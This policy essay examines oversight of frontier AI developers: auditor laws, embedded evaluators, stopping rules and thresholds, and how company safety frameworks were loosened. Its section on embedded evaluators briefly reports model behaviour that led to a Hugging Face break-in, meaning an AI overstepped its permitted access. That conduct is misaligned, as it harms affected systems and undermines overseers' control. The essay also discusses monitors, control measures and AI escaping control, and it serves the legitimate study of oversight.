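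For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also far easier to recheck than the danger from an AI model. Still, an AI certification body could copy all three measures by collecting fees from developers, choosing the laboratory for each test and having a second laboratory repeat a sample.

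California has chosen a weaker protection. Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Under the first, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency will designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being assessed may pay its auditor market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. A company that dislikes a result can still hire a different auditor the following year, as Gujarat's plants could.

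Each applicant for designation proposes its own benchmarks and methods. The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for judging applicants, and it can suspend or end a designation over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. But unless those criteria make the methods comparable, a developer could choose the auditor whose tests it expects to pass.

According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing AI systems, with a minimum level for legal compliance and a higher one for safety. The enacted law instead sets criteria for auditors, and it doesn't require any developer to hire one. Developers still have some reason to do so, because a court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm, although the audit doesn't settle the case.

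The second law sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and that a violation is grounds for removal. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with the audited company during the audit. This ban is of limited use because it ends with the audit, and an auditor who hopes for a job the following month has the same reason to be lenient.

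Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing and California's could conflict with them. OpenAI supported the laws and asked Congress for mandatory national requirements based on capability. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A developer may still replace its model twice between yearly audits.

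### Evaluators inside the companies

*Embedded evaluators* work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's, but another organisation employs them. The evaluation group Apollo Research argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its release. Tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and nobody can test those from outside. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work itself, but the incident supports its argument.

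In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. By mid-October the company had begun giving embedded access to a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. The announcement states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess, but Accenture has another potential conflict of interest because it earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models.

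EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person METR team has company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Some redaction is reasonable, since a full account of a security hole would help attackers. A regime could let the company propose redactions but require approval from the regulator, which would see the full text.

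OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

Gyges (2026), a harsher critic, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

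The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear plant and moves each of them to another site after seven years at most, so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect. METR could likewise rotate people between Anthropic and OpenAI, perhaps every year, given how fast the field moves.

The evaluators' lack of authority is more serious. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks, but the law gives those supervisors access and lets them order changes. Even these powers aren't always enough. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, and the Federal Reserve's review found that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems quickly. They had access, expertise and legal powers, but no rule that imposed a restriction if a warning was still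 unresolved after a fixed time.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings don't affect decisions. It proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. Such claims would fit well with decision triggers. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors cover every training run and evaluators find an unmonitored run, the rules could require the developer to stop that run within a day and pause the others if it hasn't closed the gap within a week.

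Amodei's November essay proposes writing embedded evaluators into law. Parekh adds that the government would have to follow a defined procedure before blocking a training run, to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions, and that companies could still be sued even if they followed the rules. OpenAI's essay, published the same day, gave government no role.

### The White House accord

In the accord of 29 September 2026, six companies accepted four layers of control: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. According to Mascellino, President Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

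The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what the companies then agreed:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt a minimum set of internal standards for the controls |
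| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene the board committee to check that the company is keeping to the accord |

The auditors therefore start up to a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as calling the standards "minimum internal standards", so the auditors may be checking each company against rules the company wrote itself.

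Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define auditors' qualifications, independence or handling of conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, or agree a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules, but other industries have had the same problem. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit services. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit.

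The accord gives outsiders a share of only one of the four jobs, measuring. The companies still set the thresholds and make the decisions, and nobody hears appeals. The accord is better than having no outside auditor, and the habits it creates could be useful if Congress later passes a law. But an auditor who finds a serious fault can only report it to the company.

### Deadlines, silence and reasons

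A regulator's deadline keeps a company from waiting indefinitely, but it can also make officials careless. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed their data. If the effect is real, an AI regulator should be able to extend a deadline once, for a fixed period and with written reasons, so that officials who aren't ready to decide have an alternative to approving.

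When officials miss the deadline, the right default depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Under EU merger law, a deal may go ahead if the European Commission fails to decide in time. A bad merger usually raises prices, and a regulator can sometimes act later. A missed deadline should never allow a developer to publish a model's weights, because nobody can take them back. It could allow a small update to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, because the regulator can still reverse it.

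A stop should need fewer people than a permission. Suppose three officials each have an 80% chance of recognising a real danger and acting on it. If all three must agree, they stop it 51% of the time, and if any one of them can act alone, 99%. The price is more false alarms. If each would wrongly stop a safe model 5% of the time, at least one of them does so in 14% of cases. (Both figures assume that the officials judge independently. Colleagues who read the same report won't.)

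One person should therefore be able to stop a model, but only briefly. For example, an engineer on duty at the developer could halt a run for 12 hours, an embedded evaluator for 24, and the regulator's duty officer for the 72 hours suggested earlier. Someone who didn't order the original stop would have to agree to each extension. Nobody should be punished for ordering a halt in good faith, even if it proves needless, because punishment would make others hesitate to order one.

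The developer needs the reasons for a decision immediately, because it can't fix or dispute a fault it hasn't been told about. The public can wait a few days for a version that leaves out details useful to attackers. SB 813 sensibly lets verification organisations redact sensitive passages from the documents they submit, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. If a regulator had to do the same, an appeal board could later check whether its redactions had protected the public or only the official responsible.

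All of this assumes that somebody reports a crossed threshold. SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger from catastrophic risk, but only if their work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices an alarming test score might not qualify. AB 1405 prohibits registered auditors from retaliating against their own employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing, which helps when an audit firm wants to please a large client.

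Precise triggers also make reporting easier. An employee only has to show that the score was above the threshold and that the deadline passed without action, instead of having to argue that a model is dangerous against colleagues who may know more. A regime should protect anyone who reports such a breach, including contractors, and let them go straight to the regulator even if their contract forbids it.

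### Stops that need no decision

A rule can also make a stop automatic, so that access closes without anyone having to order it once the indicator crosses the threshold. The main argument for this is that officials and managers come under the most pressure at that moment. An automatic stop also treats companies alike, whether or not the government favours them.

Suppose a trigger fires ten times, three times for a real danger. At the costs used earlier, $1 billion for a needless halt and $100 billion for a missed danger, stopping every time wastes $7 billion. An official who reviewed each case first and let five of the seven safe models continue would save $5 billion. But letting one dangerous model continue would cost twenty times that saving. The review is worthwhile only if the official misses fewer than one real danger in 60.

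The answer reverses if the trigger is unreliable. If only one firing in 1,000 were a true alarm, stopping every time would cause about ten times as much loss as the disaster it prevented. A new AI test has no track record, so nobody knows at first how reliable it is.

In the United States, stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day. This happened four times in March 2020, and trading resumed each time. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute halt after a fall of 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the rule. Many observers thought investors had rushed to sell before a halt could prevent them from selling. AI developers might similarly hurry to finish a training run or publish a model's weights before a test they expect to fail.

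Outsiders could abuse an automatic stop as well. If a single published jailbreak triggered a stop, a competitor or a hostile government could shut down a rival's model by finding and publishing one. Whoever runs the test would in effect make the decision, so an automatic trigger should never rely only on the developer's own measurements.

A short automatic halt, followed by a human decision, keeps most of the advantage. If a halt costs $50 million a day, seven needless three-day halts cost a total of about $1 billion instead of $7 billion. In that time an independent laboratory can repeat the test, and the official then has to give written reasons for letting the model continue. If the official does nothing, the halt should last until somebody decides, and the developer should be free to go to the appeal board on the fourth day.

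## How criteria are changed, and whether commitments hold

Stopping rules have to be changeable, because tests go out of date and models acquire abilities that no threshold covers. But a threshold doesn't bind a developer that can change it once a model reaches it.

It can be hard for outsiders to tell whether a company changed its criteria to improve them or for its own convenience. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of its quarterly safety tests three days late, and it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had led its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality. That is plausible, but a company that simply found the tests a nuisance could have given the same explanation.

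xAI's change to its framework is harder to defend. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the company's draft of February 2025 set thresholds for specific abilities. Grok 4, which xAI released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, had no such thresholds.

Companies can revise frameworks like these without anyone's permission, so the revisions since 2023 are good evidence of what happens to a commitment when it becomes inconvenient.

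### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. Anthropic's announcement said the policy required the company to "temporarily pause training" if it became able to train more powerful models before it could provide the safeguards they needed. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* described this promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. The policy allowed looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

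The company has revised the policy eight times. Some revisions added protections, such as a threshold for automated AI research in 2024. Others removed or narrowed a commitment:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Drops a fixed safety margin below each threshold | Tests can't yet support a precise margin |
| March 2025 | Drops a promise to define the next level's tests before reaching the current level | Thresholds don't fall into neat levels |
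| May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that Level 3 security must stop | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Drops the unilateral promise to pause | One company's pause could make the world less safe |
| July 2026 | Narrows the threshold for automated AI research | The threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration |

The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic first activated its Level 3 safeguards. The stated reason may well be right, but an outsider can't tell whether the company had reconsidered the threat or found the standard too hard to meet.

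Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February rewrite. First, tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. By then its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that it was high. More powerful models were available before longer trials finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, no company could provide the strictest safeguards alone. The think tank RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

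In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the Level 4 safeguards before reaching Level 3. They were still largely undefined in February 2026, nine months after it activated Level 3, so nobody could have checked whether it was meeting them. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but it rejected this as contrary to the policy's purpose.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concludes that Anthropic is "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he prefers that it break them openly rather than silently later. That seems fair. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, also describe the old policy as a commitment to pause, so people outside the company had reason to rely on it.

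The current version, 3.4, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. It was still in force in early December, according to Anthropic's policy page.

By then Anthropic had determined that it had met one of the policy's main thresholds, for AI doubling the pace of AI progress, according to a share filing of 10 November quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The 2025 policy had a similar threshold that called for safeguards beyond Level 3. Under that version, Anthropic would probably have had to pause training more capable models until it had defined and implemented those safeguards. The current version mainly calls for security research, better records of AI development, tests of alignment and safeguards,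 and risk reports with outside review.

The six-week delay that Anthropic announced later that month is no substitute for the old promise, which was supposed to hold even if management changed its mind. Amodei presents the company's November measures as voluntary, so the delay depends on management's judgement.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model could be released only if it rated medium or below after safeguards, and developed further only if it rated high or below after safeguards.

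In April 2025 OpenAI replaced the four ratings with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, saying that the lower ratings had played no part in its practical work. It also moved persuasion to other policies. It still promised to "halt further development" at the Critical threshold until it had specified adequate safeguards.

A clause added in the same revision lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, admit publicly that it is lowering its requirements, and judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are useful, especially the public admission, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

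That version was still in force in August 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting it. Its Astra model reached the Critical threshold a month later, so the company was changing the rule just as it began to matter, though the rewrite may have made it stricter.

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. If a model set off an early warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Under version 2.0, published in February 2025, the response "may" involve a hold. That version also stated that the company's adoption of the framework might depend on whether other developers adopted similar measures. Anthropic made a similar change a year later.

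*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* records further changes in version 3.0, from September 2025:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantial acceleration compared with historical rates |
| Safety case after release | The company will update it | The company may update it if it considers this necessary |
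| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Comparison with competitors' risk | No provision | Can help to justify deployment |

Google DeepMind attributed the update partly to lessons from earlier versions, but the study found no clear justification for these changes. The change in the first row is probably the most serious. If AI doubled the pace of research, people outside the company could point to the number in the old wording, but under the new wording the company could reply that twice as fast isn't substantial.

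### Twelve frameworks compared

The study, which the research group SaferAI first published in December 2025, graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern their own decisions. They come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment.

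| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the gap must therefore have causes other than unsolved problems.

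One criterion asks for a clear policy to halt development if safeguards can't reach the required level. No company scored above 50%. Eight of the 12 scored 25% or below, and each of the other four had left itself a way out:

- OpenAI promised to halt development but didn't cover withdrawing a model already in use.
- Anthropic promised to pause training, with weaker wording for models in use.
- Meta promised to stop only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat, so a second, equally dangerous model might not count.
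- xAI wrote that it "may" shut a system down if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

By contrast, 10 of the 12 scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead. Companies seem much more willing to describe who will decide than to commit to stopping at a particular result.

The overall ranking deserves less weight. The study grades what companies wrote, so a company with strict practices but a short document does badly. A company can also score well by promising to act at a threshold that is far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati AI company that came third. The study graded Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which still included a promise to pause. Anthropic has since removed that promise, so its score for halting would presumably be lower now.

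### Would stopping alone help?

The main argument for loosening these promises is competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that total risk depends on what every developer does. It says that if one pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses the ability to do research on the most advanced models and to influence the industry.

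For this to justify continuing, the careful company must reduce the risk from other companies by more than it adds. Suppose its competitors create a 5% chance of catastrophe, and carrying on would add another percentage point. Its research and example must then bring the competitors' 5% below 4%. Nobody has measured this effect. Amodei considers it strong. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and writes that those companies almost always take more interest in the practices afterward.

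But he concedes that staying ahead speeds up the whole field, which counts against continuing. He adds in a footnote that Anthropic would have some influence even if it weren't in the lead. A company that fell a few months behind would therefore keep some of the benefit that the argument assumes it would lose.

The argument also works better for misuse than for loss of control. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, since "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If criminals can already get usable weapons advice from one public model, a second model does add little risk. But two models that might escape human control are separate dangers. If each has an independent 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, the second raises the total chance from 3% to 5.9%. Clauses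 about competitors should therefore be limited to misuse.

How much a company loses by stopping depends on how long it stops. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 each lasted about two weeks or less while its competitors continued, and Anthropic has accepted a pause of at least six weeks. Both companies evidently thought they could tolerate pauses of that length. The competition argument is much more persuasive against a pause that lasts until a company can resist the most capable intelligence agencies, which might take years.

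Companies have commercial as well as safety reasons to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October share filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. When a company has that much to gain from continuing, someone else should check its claim that stopping would make the world less safe.

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed **coordinated pausing**, in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and notify the others, which would pause similar work until they had adequate precautions. The first company to find a danger would then lose little by reporting it. But companies that refused to join could carry on. Competition law may also forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back products, a problem a regulator could solve by authorising the agreement.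 A company that had fallen behind might raise a false alarm to make the leader stop, so the regulator could require an independent laboratory to confirm the danger before the others had to pause.

**Binding law.** A law would apply the same threshold to a company and its competitors. If one company crossed the threshold and had to stop, a competitor four months behind could catch up, but would then have to meet the same requirements before going further. This answers the argument well for companies in one country, but not for companies abroad. Anthropic's own policy favours third parties judging the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and countries harmonising their standards.

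**Conditional commitments.** Anthropic's policy still contains two promises to delay, both concerning "highly capable" models, those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. First, if Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their safety.

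These conditions leave out what is probably the usual case, in which a competitor is close behind and nobody outside can judge its safeguards. Even fairly good evidence may not be enough, so uncertainty favours continuing. If Anthropic were 80% sure of each of four competitors' safeguards, and the four judgements were independent, it would be only 41% sure of all four.

A better conditional promise would depend on something easy to check. A company could publish, in full, a criterion for stopping that takes effect once named competitors have signed the same text. Countries use this method for treaties. The Paris climate agreement, for example, came into force only after at least 55 countries, accounting for at least 55% of global emissions, had joined. No company would have to commit first or guess its competitors' intentions. Each would still need some assurance that the others were keeping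 their commitments, which evaluators working inside each company could provide.

### Rules for changing the rules

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a company oversight body that can object to a change but cannot block it. The company must record the differences in a change log and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it can change the policy without advance notice. But if Anthropic relies heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks to justify going ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report.

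Anthropic's record-keeping is worth copying. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* cites the February rewrite as evidence that companies can explain their changes publicly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* also keeps the original wording and target date of each safety goal the company has completed or significantly changed, which makes it harder to weaken a goal and then announce success.

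Under California's SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. But the developer can also change the framework, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification. It can therefore remove a commitment it expects to break before publishing its reasons.

The operator of an American nuclear reactor needs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's approval before making its security plan less effective, but can make other changes to the plan without asking. A similar rule for AI would let a developer or regulator respond to a new danger within days, but relaxing a threshold would take longer.

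It isn't always obvious whether a change loosens or tightens the criteria. Testing every six months instead of every three seems looser, but may find more problems if the tests are better. One check is to apply the old and new rules to models from the past two years, and count the change as a loosening if the new rules would have allowed any model that the old ones would have stopped. Because there are so few frontier models, this check will miss some loosenings, so an independent reviewer should also have the power to classify a change as one.

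If loosening is too difficult, regulators may set lenient thresholds at the start for fear of being stuck with strict ones. Obsolete rules would also remain in force and stop safe models. The procedure therefore has to be slow enough to resist pressure but still usable. With illustrative numbers, it might read:

> The certification body must review every threshold each January and July. It may tighten a threshold with 14 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency. To loosen one, it must publish the new wording, its reasons, and the result of applying both versions to every model assessed in the past two years. It must accept comments for 60 days and then obtain the appeal board's consent. A looser threshold does not apply to any model whose training began before the body published the proposal.

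The last sentence of this clause matters more than the notice period. A company that expects a model to cross a threshold could propose a change three months early and wait out any fixed notice period, but it couldn't use the change to help that model pass. The fixed review dates also help, because a scheduled revision is less suspicious than one made in the week a model fails.

Under such a rule, Anthropic could still have proposed its February rewrite, but someone outside the company would have had to agree to it. They might have agreed, since undefined safeguards were a poor basis for a promise. The old promise would still have covered any model already in training. The rule wouldn't bind the legislature, which could repeal the whole procedure, but only by a public vote.
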